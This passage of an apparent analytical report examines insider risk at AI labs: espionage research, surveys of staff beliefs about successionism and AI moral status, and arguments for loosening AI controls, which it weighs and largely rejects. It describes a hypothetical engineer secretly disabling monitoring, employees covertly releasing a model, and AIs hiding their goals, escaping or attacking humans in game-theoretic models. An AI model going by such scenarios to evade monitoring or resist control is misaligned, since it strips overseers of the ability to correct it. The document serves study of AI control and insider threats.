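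If Irvin is right, a belief affects whom an insider helps more than whether he betrays anyone. The assessors who thought Montes wanted to retaliate against authority had a similar idea. But the argument is hard to test. Most people who act on a conviction, including those who march, write letters or resign, feel righteous about it, so the feeling cannot explain why a few turn to espionage. Charney's interviews do not help much, because none of his three subjects was an ideological spy who refused payment.

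Ursula Wilder, a CIA psychologist, treats espionage and leaking together in the agency's *Psych of Leaking Espionage* because both involve deliberate abuse of access to secrets. She explains them by three factors: a flawed personality (such as a narcissistic or immature one), a personal crisis, and an easy opportunity. Belief is not one of the three, although a person in crisis may seize on a cause.

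If belief alone were enough, AI staff with equally strong beliefs and equal access would pose about the same risk, whatever else was happening in their lives. If Charney or Wilder is right, the risk would be concentrated among believers who were also in serious personal trouble. Montes's like-minded fellow students are some evidence that belief alone is not enough, but most of them had no secrets to give away and were probably never asked to spy.

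### What personal crises can explain

PERSEREC recorded troubles in offenders' lives as well as their motives. In the 2008 edition, Herbig found that 57 of 173 people, or 33%, had gone through at least one major change or crisis, such as a divorce, a bereavement, a new relationship or a move, in the six to eight months before they first attempted espionage. Of the full 209 people in the 2017 appendix, about a third reportedly had trouble with debt, 10% had marital problems and 9% had separated or divorced. An immediate financial crisis seems to have been the final trigger for 16 people, and a conflict at work or with someone close to them for another 16.

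These figures are probably too low, because newspapers describe the private lives of famous spies in detail and those of obscure ones hardly at all. Yet they may exaggerate the importance of crises, because nobody knows how many of the millions of other people with access to secrets had a similar crisis in any given eight months and did nothing wrong. When Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer, blamed his spying on the costs of his divorce, the prosecutor replied that many people get divorced and don't spy for the Russians.

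PERSEREC also did not report the crises separately for each motive. The debts are most informative about the people who spied for money. The published tables don't show whether ideological spies were also in crisis when they started, as Wilder's account would suggest.

### The critical path

Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers brought many of these ideas together in a 2015 article on what they call the "critical path", a model of how an employee becomes a serious insider threat. Each step along the path makes a hostile act more likely.

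The path begins with a predisposition, such as a psychiatric problem, a history of breaking rules, great difficulty getting along with others, or contacts who might encourage a crime. Most people with one of these never harm their employer. Stress then acts on the predisposition. It may come from a death, a divorce or a demotion. Even happy events such as a marriage or a promotion can unsettle a person for a while, according to Herbig's summary of Shaw's earlier work.

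Next, the strain starts to show in the person's behavior. The employee may quarrel with colleagues, ignore security rules, or try to get at information unrelated to the job. Managers can make things worse by failing to notice, by noticing and doing nothing, or by punishing or dismissing the employee in a way that adds to the grievance while leaving the person with access. The hostile act comes at the end of this sequence.

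Other research supports parts of the model. In 2006 Band and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared spies with employees who had sabotaged computer systems. According to Herbig, they found that most people in both groups had personal predispositions that raised the risk, that stressful events usually contributed, and that organizations had often ignored or missed earlier rule violations. The comparison is useful for AI labs because it covers sabotage as well as espionage. The British government has also used the model. NPSA lists Shaw and Sellers among the sources for *If you have people, you have an Insider Risk*, a case study of David Smith, an embassy guard who passed information to Russia.

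Ideology is not a separate step on the path, but it can matter at several points. Suppose an engineer who has always resented authority comes to believe that his company's models can suffer. He argues against a new monitoring system and loses, and soon afterward a colleague who backed it gets a promotion he had missed out on. He begins to skip required logs. His manager notices but says nothing, and a month later the engineer secretly turns off part of the monitoring. His belief made the lost argument painful and determined what he attacked, but his resentment, the missed promotion and the manager's silence also contributed. A researcher coding the case by motive would have trouble choosing between "ideology" and "disgruntlement".

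An important weakness of the critical path model is that the researchers developed it by looking back at people who had already done harm. In hindsight it is easy to find a stressful event or a broken rule in almost anyone's past. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) found that 80% of known spies had shown at least one of the problems that officials consider when they grant security clearances, such as debt or heavy drinking. But it concluded that these problems could not predict espionage, because they are so common among people with clearances and espionage is so rare. The model is more useful for understanding how an employee's situation is getting worse than for estimating the chance that he will act.

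### From ideological spies to believers who spy

PERSEREC and CPNI estimate the share of known offenders who acted from ideology, or P(ideology | offense), where the bar means "given". An AI lab needs to know what share of its staff with strong convictions will secretly break a control, or P(offense | ideology). Even perfect data on offenders' motives would not be enough to estimate that second share.

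The two can differ greatly. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 people have sensitive access, 10 of them betray their employer, and 4 of those 10 hold a certain belief. Believers then make up 40% of offenders, but whether they are more likely to offend than other people with access depends on how many of the 100,000 share the belief.

| Share of all staff who hold the belief | Offenders per 10,000 believers | Offenders per 10,000 others | Believers' risk compared with others' |
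|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 0.75 | 2.7 times as high |
| 40% | 1.0 | 1.0 | The same |
| 60% | 0.67 | 1.5 | Less than half as high |

Believers commit 40% of the offenses in every row, yet they are riskier than others in the first row and safer in the last. In general, if *s* is the share of offenders who hold the belief and *b* is the share of all staff who hold it, then

relative risk = [*s* / (1 − *s*)] ÷ [*b* / (1 − *b*)]

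The result is above 1 only when the belief is more common among offenders than among all staff. PERSEREC and CPNI have no comparison group of employees who stayed loyal, so they provide no figure for *b*. They also do not measure *s* exactly, because the share of spies who hold a belief can be larger than the share who act on it. For example, a convinced communist may spy for money.

Ideology can motivate some employees to break a lab's rules even if believers, as a group, are less likely than their colleagues to do so. For example, belief in the lab's mission might lead a few employees to violate its rules while making many others more careful.

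### The spies nobody caught

Undetected spies may have different motives from known ones. Sudden wealth attracts attention, and Herbig records unexplained affluence for 44 of the 209 offenders. A few others were discovered because they offered secrets for sale. A careful ideological spy who takes no money avoids both risks. This suggests that the known cases understate how often ideology is the motive, but nobody can say by how much. Leakers who act from conviction bias the known cases in the opposite direction, because publishing secrets alerts the authorities at once.

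Government policy also affects who appears in the database. Herbig and Wiskoff attribute part of a threefold rise in public espionage cases in the 1980s to new laws and a greater willingness to prosecute. Before that, officials often preferred to deal with spies quietly rather than reveal secrets in court. No public database records the insider cases that AI companies settle in private.

The government data most strongly support the conclusion that known espionage is very rare. In the 2008 edition, Herbig counted 126 offenders who had held security clearances, out of what she describes as millions of people with access over six decades. If the total was only two million, about one person in 16,000 became a known spy. Even if nine spies escaped for every one caught, the rate would be about one in 1,600 over a career.

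An AI lab cannot assume this rate applies to its own staff, because those employees had passed government background checks and faced prison if caught. But the figure shows that a higher relative risk might still mean little for any one person. If the ordinary rate were one in 1,600 and believers were three times as likely to offend as others, more than 99.8% of believers would never offend.

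## Finding out what AI lab staff believe

To compare believers with their colleagues, a lab needs to know *b*, the share of all staff who hold the belief. It can estimate *b* by surveying staff anonymously, reading what they say in public, following discussions inside the company, or guessing from the kind of people it hires. All four methods can miss the most secretive believers.

### How a lab could find out

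An anonymous survey can reach people who never talk about their views at work, but only if they trust that it is anonymous. Anonymity is hard to guarantee on a small team. If 12 engineers can copy the model weights and the survey records each person's team and seniority, a manager may be able to work out who gave which answer. Someone who thinks AI should replace humanity has good reason to lie or leave the form blank.

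Survey researchers have a partial remedy called randomized response. Each employee secretly flips a coin, answers "yes" on heads whatever they believe, and answers truthfully on tails. A "yes" then gives nobody away, but the lab can still estimate how many people hold the belief:

share of believers = 2 × (share answering yes) − 1

If 520 of 1,000 employees answer yes, the estimate is 4%. But the coin adds so much noise that the margin of error is about six percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to 10%. This makes the method too imprecise for rare beliefs, though it works for common ones.

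People with strong views may also be more eager to respond. If 5% of staff hold a belief and are three times as likely as their colleagues to respond, they will make up 14% of respondents. Fear of exposure would lower that figure, and the results alone don't show which effect is larger.

Public statements are easy to collect but come only from people who are willing to speak. Michael Druggan, an xAI employee, expressed accelerationist opinions on X and shortly afterward announced that he no longer worked there because of "things I posted on this account relating to my stance on AI philosophy". The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who recounts this in *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), suspects that accelerationists at AI companies generally keep quiet. Employees who are frightened of AI may also hold back. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote in a post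 that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press, but that "I hear the same people express fear privately" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

Internal discussion can reveal opinions that staff would never post publicly. But a few talkative people can dominate a channel, and employees who know managers are reading will be careful. Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba, said less about her politics after an investigator asked about them.

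Inferring beliefs from hiring is the weakest method. Fast growth and high pay bring in people with ordinary reasons for wanting a job, even if a company with a strong mission seems likely to attract people who believe in it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly worries that new hires don't share the company's mission, according to Landymore's mockingly titled *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats* (2026).

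Hendrycks argues that utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one that produces the most total wellbeing, have great influence at AI companies. He points to staff with roots in effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible, and to friendships and marriages among its leading figures. Such ties are poor evidence of what any one person thinks about AI. The movement has long worried about human extinction and also takes the suffering of nonhuman minds seriously, so a background in it could indicate fear of AI, sympathy for AI, or both.

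### What surveys of AI researchers show

The two largest recent surveys covered AI researchers in general and took place in 2024, before most of the progress that now alarms lab staff. Tech Brew (2025) describes one by University College London (UCL), with more than 4,200 respondents, 71% of whom had PhDs. In it, 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were roughly equal, and 9% saw more risks. As the main potential benefits, 75% chose wider access to education, 72% chose easier jobs, and 57% chose better access to healthcare.

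These answers show optimism, which is much more common than accelerationism. A researcher can expect AI to do more good than harm and still want companies to slow down.

Only 4% of the people the UCL team approached responded, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. AI Impacts is a research group with an interest in the comparison, because it runs a competing survey, which the FAQ defends. It reports a 15% response rate for its own 2023 edition, which had 2,778 respondents. It also complains that the UCL team did not make clear how it chose whom to survey and apparently discarded a fifth of the completed forms.

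With a response rate of 4%, the optimists who responded make up only about 2% of everyone the team approached. The true share could be anywhere from about 2%, if nobody who didn't respond was optimistic, to about 98%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is plausible, but the large sample doesn't rule them out, because more respondents reduce random error without reducing bias.

The two surveys asked different questions about the danger of AI, and their results seem to contradict each other. The UCL team asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of the 3,718 who answered mentioned existential risk, and that many more worried about how people would use AI once it left the lab. AI Impacts asked 1,580 researchers in 2024 to estimate the probability of catastrophe. *AI Safety Is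 Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and that 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

Both results can be right. A researcher may think AI has a one in ten chance of ending in disaster but worry most about disinformation, which is already happening. An assessor who saw only the UCL figure would underestimate how much AI researchers fear disaster, and one who saw only the AI Impacts figure would overestimate it. A lab that surveys its own staff should therefore ask about the specific belief it cares about, since an open question about worries or hopes will miss most of the people who hold it.

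*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) provides the most useful figures on moral status. It asked AI researchers and the public how much various capacities contribute to making a being deserve moral consideration for its own sake. The table shows the answers of 525 AI researchers.

| Capacity | Contributes "a great deal" | Contributes "not at all" |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant or unpleasant experiences | 41% | 5% |
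| Emotions | 41% | 6% |
| Free will | 38% | 12% |
| Any subjective experience | 30% | 6% |
| Intelligence | 14% | 31% |

Most of these researchers gave intelligence little or no weight when asked what would make a being matter. People who share this view should therefore not feel much sympathy for a model just because it solves harder problems. They might sympathize with a model that seems to suffer, whether or not it feels anything. However, a researcher who thinks suffering matters a great deal may be certain that no current model can suffer.

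The estimates of support for successionism are much less reliable. Hendrycks cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who estimates that about 5% of AI professionals think AI will be fitter for survival and that "we should embrace that and just go extinct". Critch estimates that about 10% think humans should let AI replace them because it will be morally superior. Both figures are his impressions rather than survey results. Together, the two groups would make up between 10% and 15% of AI professionals, depending on how much they overlap.

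All of these figures describe groups other than AI lab staff. The closest is the UCL team's finding that researchers in industry were about as likely as academics to name existential risk as their main worry, but "industry" includes many companies that have never trained a frontier model. Surveys of people who publish papers also miss most of the security engineers, system administrators and managers who can weaken a lab's controls.

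### Successionists in their own words

A few prominent people have said things that sound successionist, and their access to advanced AI varies widely. Larry Page, the cofounder and former chief executive of Google, thinks that superintelligent AI is "just the next step in evolution", according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). According to a secondhand account, he has also dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness from AI as "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense". Page has been closer to power over a frontier developer than almost anyone else on record with such views, but that doesn't show that he handles its models or safety controls.

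Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI through trial and error), said in 2023 that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". Asked on another occasion about human extinction, he said "I think it would be OK" if humans really were holding the universe back. Sutton had been a senior scientist at Google DeepMind but, according to Jacobin, had left by the time of his 2023 remarks.

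Guillaume Verdon, a founder of the accelerationist movement e/acc, has called it "counter-productive" to stay attached to the human form if the aim is to increase the intelligence in the universe. He founded a chip startup, and nothing public suggests that he has had inside access to a leading lab's models. Druggan did work at a frontier lab, but what he had access to there is not public.

Musk controls xAI, so his views could affect its safety rules directly. In October 2026 he wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) notes that many readers, including the AI critic Gary Marcus, took this to mean that machines should replace humans. The sentence can be read that way, but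 Musk did not say what should happen to humans afterwards.

Torres, a longtime critic of Silicon Valley's hopes for a posthuman future, also thinks the word "successionism" hides an important distinction. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) argues that many technologists want to become the posthumans who replace our species, perhaps by uploading their minds to computers. They need an AI that does what they want, so they have a reason to support controls. The successionists whom the journalist Sigal Samuel describes in Vox think AI is humanity's rightful heir and that it is wrong to "keep the machines down". A survey that asked only whether posthumans should succeed humanity would count both groups together, although only the second has an obvious reason to oppose controls.

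The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians that some people in the industry want to see AI replace humanity, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He pointed to many public comments expressing this view but gave no numbers. Quotations can show that some influential people hold the view but not how common it is, because the speakers are famous partly for saying such things.

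### The dispute over Anthropic's philosophers

In September 2026 a public argument broke out over whether sympathy for AI had made Anthropic dangerous. In an essay published on September 9, Hendrycks used "suicidal compassion" to mean a concern for sentient AIs so impartial that it could lead people to sacrifice humanity for them. He argued that if AIs could feel much more pleasure than humans from the same resources, a consistent utilitarian would give the resources to the AIs.

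Hendrycks supports this with a paper by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who discuss digital minds that gain far more wellbeing from resources than humans do. They describe a compromise in which such minds receive 99.99% of all resources and humans receive 0.01%. Hendrycks thinks this shows what utilitarians prioritize. He imagines the public voting to keep AI under human control, and utilitarian employees releasing an AI anyway because they expect it to make better decisions.

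Hendrycks calls the influence of utilitarianism an "insider threat", a term he uses more broadly than usual. It covers employees who openly shape a model's values with their company's approval, as well as those who might secretly set a model free, though he gives no example of the latter. He also concedes that perhaps none of the influential employees he has in mind would endorse human extinction. His argument overlooks that a utilitarian who wanted a universe full of happy AIs would still need reliable ways to control AI during its development, because a system with the wrong goals might produce no happiness for anyone.

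A week later, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, which competes with Anthropic, published *A warning about ‘model welfare’* on his own website. He criticized Claude's constitution, the document Anthropic uses to train its models' values. The constitution says "We are not sure whether Claude is a moral patient", meaning a being whose interests matter morally, and calls the question "live enough to warrant caution". Suleyman argued that a model trained on such passages might act as if it were entitled to freedoms and rights, which would make it harder to control. If he is right, the training could also give the model an argument to use on sympathetic staff.

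The Washington Free Beacon used the phrase "suicidal compassion" on September 25, possibly borrowing it from Hendrycks. The outlet charged in its headline that Anthropic officials "think AI might be justified in going rogue against the humans enslaving it". Sibarium opened the article with the essay on moral status by Joe Carlsmith, who works on Claude's constitution. He quoted Carlsmith as saying of possibly conscious AIs that "the default plan is to treat them like property".

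In context, Carlsmith was discussing what humans might owe to AIs that turned out to be conscious. Someone can object to treating such beings as property without thinking that a model would be right to rebel, or that an employee should help it. The outlet's headline treats these views as the same. On October 19 it followed up with Sibarium's *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* (2026), an article on the ethicists who shape Claude's values. The complaint in its title is now about their theories of morality, which have even less to do with whether they would break a rule.

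The Free Beacon, Hendrycks and Suleyman all take sides in this argument, and Hendrycks promotes a rival moral theory of his own. Their quotations are still useful evidence that concern for AI's moral status is an official position at Anthropic. The Free Beacon also quotes Amodei as saying that AI systems "may be deserving of important rights". An employee with such concerns can raise them openly at Anthropic, which weakens one reason for acting in secret. But official approval may make the belief more common, or lead an employee to think that the company would privately approve of breaking a rule for a model's sake.

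People can sympathize with AI models and still support controls on them. Kyle Fish, who works on AI welfare at Anthropic, acknowledged in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that restricting and monitoring models might, on some theories, violate their freedom or rights. But he rejected giving models internet access, a huge budget and no safeguards, and said that a company that cared only about their welfare would end up in "very concerning territory". One public interview cannot show what he or his colleagues would do under pressure.

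### Staff who want more control

Much of the strongest feeling lab employees expressed publicly in late 2026 was fear. Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. According to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), he said his concern came from seeing firsthand how fast AI systems were improving while nobody knew how to control them safely.

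Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings before. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) points out that this time, unlike before, important employees who were staying at Anthropic publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment" for superintelligence.

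Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work and has since joined its board, wrote that if people built superintelligence without better alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him, but also cautions that inside a lab a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Such a number shows serious worry, but it is a poor measure of how strongly a person feels or what they would do about it.

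By November the worry extended to specific models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees felt that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

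OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so harmed the company, and that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security. It also warned that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". That matters because some people want to reserve the strongest models for use inside the companies. Such a policy would protect the public from some kinds of misuse but leave the most capable models in the hands of insiders.

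Mills's two dozen sources are not a random sample. The two companies employ thousands of people, some of her sources may work elsewhere, and contented employees have little reason to call a reporter. "Many employees" could mean a majority or a vocal minority. The reports are stronger evidence about the direction of staff opinion than about how widely it is shared, since they describe open demands for more caution at the two companies where critics most often accuse staff of being too fond of AI.

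Skeptics suspect that companies encourage such warnings to make their products look powerful or to win favorable regulation. Alexander replies that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried, and that the leaders now giving warnings gave the same ones before they had companies to promote. Coxon's resignation is also hard to explain as marketing, because he accused his own employer of gambling with people's lives.

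### How large each group could be

| Belief | Best available figure | What it suggests about lab staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI has more benefits than risks | 54% of AI researchers (Tech Brew) | Probably common, but most who hold it need not oppose controls |
| AI systems may have moral status | No figure for staff | Common enough at Anthropic to shape official documents |
| AI should be allowed to replace humanity | 10–15% of AI professionals, if Critch is right (Hendrycks) | Anything from a handful of people to about one in seven |
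| AI has at least a 10% chance of causing extinction or permanent disempowerment | Over half of AI researchers (Alexander) | Probably common at Anthropic and OpenAI |

These groups overlap. Carlsmith works on preventing an AI takeover and also thinks AI may have moral status, so he probably belongs in at least two rows. Each group is also larger than the one a security team should worry about, people who think a particular control is wrong and that they would be justified in secretly breaking it. None of these surveys measured that group.

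Uncertainty about how many staff are successionists is enough by itself to make a risk estimate almost meaningless. Suppose a lab learned that successionists would commit 20% of its insider offenses. They would be about 1.4 times as likely to offend as everyone else if they made up 15% of staff, but about 25 times as likely if they made up 1%. The lab cannot tell from Critch's guess and a few famous quotations which share is closer to the truth.

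## Testing the arguments for weakening controls

An employee who pities a model, or is impatient for its benefits, still needs a reason to think that secretly breaking a control would be right. Philosophers, lawyers and executives have published serious arguments for loosening the controls on AI, based on the moral status of AI systems, the harm of delaying AI's benefits, or the danger of leaving powerful AI in a few hands. A model or an outsider could repeat any of these arguments to an employee. None of the works discussed below recommends secretly circumventing controls. This section examines their premises one by one to show how far each argument goes and what else a person would have to assume to justify acting alone.

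### From moral status to looser controls

1. Some AI models may be moral patients.
2. If a being may be a moral patient, people should not confine it, deceive it, watch it constantly or alter its mind without a strong reason.
3. Labs do all of this to their models.
4. The labs' reasons are not strong enough.
5. So labs should loosen their controls.

In "The Stakes of AI Moral Status", Carlsmith makes a vivid case for taking premise 1 seriously. He recalls a hospital patient whose doctors assumed she was unconscious, and who later described the pain and terror of their procedures. He also describes a baby who had open heart surgery in the 1980s with a drug to paralyze him but no anesthetic, when many doctors thought it unproven that babies feel pain. If people make the same mistake about AI, the suffering could be enormous. He roughly estimates that training one frontier model takes as much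 computation as a human brain performs in 10,000 years. But computation is not the same as experience, so the estimate shows only how much could be at stake if premise 1 is true.

Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft rejects premise 1. "We should not treat models as though they have feelings, preferences, rights", he wrote in September 2026, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. One of his objections is that the evidence is circular, because Claude repeats the uncertainty about its moral status that it learned from its constitution, and people take this as a sign of an inner self.

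This is a good reason to ignore what a model says about its own feelings, but it does not show that the model has none, because a conscious being could also have learned what to say about its feelings. Suleyman calls AIs "internally hollow" but admits that the science of consciousness is unsettled. He relies on the neuroscientist Anil Seth for the idea that consciousness may need a living body. Yet Seth has written that even if conscious AI is unlikely, "it is unwise to dismiss the possibility altogether" (quoted in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, 2024). Premise 1 is therefore defensible as long as the word "may" stays in it.

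Premises 2 and 3 also have respectable support. MINT Lab's *AI Welfare*, a review of recent research, credits the philosophers Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims with identifying a structural tension between AI safety and AI welfare. Many standard safety measures would raise serious ethical questions if applied to a person. In *AI alignment versus AI ethical treatment* (2025), Bradley and Saad think the most obvious way to avoid the conflict would be not to build AIs that merit moral consideration, but they doubt that this is realistic.

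Premise 4 is much weaker, and Carlsmith himself provides one of the best objections to it. He warns that treating AIs as moral patients when they are not could significantly raise the risk that rogue AIs kill everyone. He compares the error to saving two teddy bears from a fire instead of a child. Some people answer that it is safer to assume that AIs matter, but Carlsmith replies that some trade-offs have no safe option.

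Loosening controls might not help the AIs. *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact* relays an argument by Carl Shulman that an AI takeover could be even worse for AI welfare. An AI that seized power would not necessarily care about other AIs.

Accepting all five premises supports only a conclusion about what labs should do. In *AI Welfare Risks*, for example, Adrià Moret argues that restrictions on behavior and some kinds of training could harm near-future AIs, and he proposes three policies for labs to adopt. Covert action begins when one employee decides for everyone else that premise 4 is true of a particular control.

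### Freedom as a safety measure

Some writers want to give AIs more freedom for the sake of human safety, whether or not AIs can suffer. Matthew Barnett argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that an AI whose owner can shut it down or retrain it at any time has a reason to hide its real goals and try to escape. If the law let it own property and make contracts, it could pursue those goals openly. Barnett still thinks that some controls are wise and that rights should complement them.

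One commenter compared this to stopping burglary by giving the burglars money. The commenter argued that wherever the law draws the line, an AI that wants something beyond it will look for sneaky ways to get it. Barnett answered with an imaginary AI of roughly human ability that only wants to make paperclips. Barnett argued that this AI would trade honestly rather than steal, because theft could get it shut down, while trade would let it keep buying paperclips.

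The commenter replied that AIs don't get sick. An AI might therefore secretly start a pandemic if doing so would double its expected wealth, even after allowing for a 40% chance of getting caught. Barnett's answer works for AIs that have more to lose than to gain from crime, but they will only stay in that position if someone catches offenders. Giving AIs rights would change what labs and governments need to police, but they would still need to police it.

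*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) uses game theory to develop a similar argument. It models humans and AIs with conflicting goals, each able to attack the other or leave it alone. The payoffs below are illustrative, with the AIs' payoff listed first.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

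If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by holding off. If humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by keeping the peace. Attacking is therefore better for the AIs either way, and the same reasoning applies to humans. Both sides attack and end up with 1,000 each, although peace would have given each 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

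A sympathetic employee might expect basic protections, such as a right against deletion, to solve the problem. Salib and Goldstein model a case in which humans exploit AIs within limits instead of destroying them. If the AIs obey, they get a payoff of 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AIs would get only 1,000 from a war, and humans would get only 3,000 from leaving the AIs alone, so neither side gains by changing course.

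But this peace is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 to humans instead of 5,000, they would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AIs. That would leave humans with less than 3,000, so no set of protections would work. The AIs might also doubt that humans would keep their promise. The peace also depends on humans continuing to exploit the AIs, because if humans leave them alone, the AIs do best by attacking.

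Salib and Goldstein therefore favor giving AIs rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A trade leaves both sides better off, and many years of trade could be worth more than a victory that ends it. In this version of the game, cooperation and war are both stable, depending on which one each side expects from the other. Granting rights early therefore helps show that humans intend to cooperate.

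Salib and Goldstein admit that these rights could make things worse. A moderately powerful AI could use its wealth to become so strong that it no longer feared a war or needed trade. To prevent this, they would attach duties to the rights. AIs could not invest in weapons, and could improve their own abilities only with human oversight. AIs might also have to record how they used computing power and cooperate with monitoring. Salib and Goldstein also address the worry that society could not take the rights back. They expect that people would unite to do so after AIs did something frightening, but this works only if the first serious attack fails.

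An employee's secret act would produce none of the benefits in this model. An engineer who switches off a monitor cannot give the AI an enforceable contract or commit anyone else to peace. In the table, his act amounts to humans leaving the AIs alone while the AIs still do best by attacking, which is the outcome where humans get nothing. He may also have removed the monitoring that Salib and Goldstein would make a condition of AI rights.

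### From AI's benefits to the cost of delay

1. Advanced AI will bring very large benefits, such as cures for diseases.
2. The sooner they arrive, the more people they will help.
3. A particular control delays them.
4. The delay does more harm than the control prevents.
5. So the lab should drop the control.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a classic version of the first two premises in a 2003 paper, "Astronomical Waste". He calculated that delaying technological progress could prevent a vast number of future lives from being lived. But he concluded that a utilitarian should care far more about safety than speed, because cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. This conclusion depends on counting people who might live in the distant future. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has more reason to hurry, because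 many of them would die during a delay.

A newer version of the argument concerns defense. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that the strongest argument he saw for quickly training much smarter models was the need to defend against other AI. In the same statement, which Willison quotes, he warned against using this as "an excuse for recklessness" and specified that the defensive AI must be aligned, meaning it must reliably pursue the goals people intend. His argument supports building powerful models quickly but gives little support to skipping the checks that show whether the models can be trusted.

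A made-up example shows why premise 4 is so hard to establish. A lab has a new model that would speed up medical research, and a safety test would delay its release by six months. Suppose that the delay would cost 200,000 lives, and that the catastrophe the test might prevent would kill all 8 billion people. If *d* is the amount by which the test lowers the chance of that catastrophe, then

expected lives saved by the test = *d* × 8,000,000,000

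The two sides balance when *d* is 200,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000, or 1 in 40,000.

| Reduction in the chance of catastrophe (*d*) | Expected lives saved by the test | Lives lost to the delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8,000,000 | 200,000 | Run the test |
| 1 in 40,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | Neither |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 | 200,000 | Release now |

Nobody can measure *d* well enough to distinguish the top row from the bottom one. An employee impatient for cures can settle on one in a million, a frightened colleague can settle on one in a thousand, and neither can prove the other wrong. The size of the catastrophe also matters. If the worst outcome were 10 million deaths, the test would have to lower the risk by two percentage points to be worth the delay.

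*d* is also easy to confuse with the overall risk from AI. Salib and Goldstein cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers put the chance of losing control of AI, resulting in extinction or something similarly bad, at about 19% on average. A person can accept that figure and still think that one badly designed test does nothing to lower it. If the test is useless, the employee has a good case for replacing it with a better or faster one, and can make that case openly.

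If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model without testing it, waiting prevents less harm, but fewer patients die because of the delay, since they can benefit from the rival's model in the meantime.

Deaths during a delay are as permanent as deaths in a catastrophe, but a lab can end a delay whenever it learns more, while a catastrophe would leave nobody to correct the mistake. This makes waiting more attractive when the estimates are poor, though it cannot justify waiting forever.

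A lab or a government may reasonably weigh lives in this way and decide to release the model, but an employee who secretly shortens the test imposes a private guess about *d* on billions of people. Even colleagues who expect great things from AI might guess differently. In the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Pachocki and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, asked the US to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research.

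### From fear of monopoly to shared weights

1. It is dangerous for a few companies or governments to control the most powerful AI.
2. Keeping model weights secret leaves them in control.
3. Sharing the weights would spread that power.
4. Wider access would do less harm than the monopoly.
5. So the weights should be available to others.

In July 2026, Microsoft organized a prominent letter in favor of open weights, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership." The 235 companies that signed it included Nvidia and Amazon, and OpenAI joined later. According to Willison, the letter warned that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. With open weights, many more researchers could look for faults and fix them.

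Anthropic did not sign. Amodei replied for the company three days later, stressing the danger of people using models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and of authoritarian governments building more powerful models than the United States has. He added that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

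The letter's point about hidden failures is strong, but it does not establish premise 3. A company could let independent researchers test a closed model thoroughly without giving everyone a copy. The company would still have power over the model, so someone who mainly fears concentrated power might still want the weights released. That person then has to defend premise 4, which depends on what the particular model can do. Publishing a weak model may be harmless even if publishing one that can design weapons would be a disaster.

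Some atomic scientists feared a monopoly on the bomb for similar reasons. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project, hoping to prevent an arms race. They refused, and agreed to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians. Bohr kept making his case, and in 1950 he published an open letter to the United Nations. Theodore Hall, who had a similar fear, secretly helped the Soviets instead. The two men largely agreed about the danger, so that belief cannot explain why only Hall became a spy.

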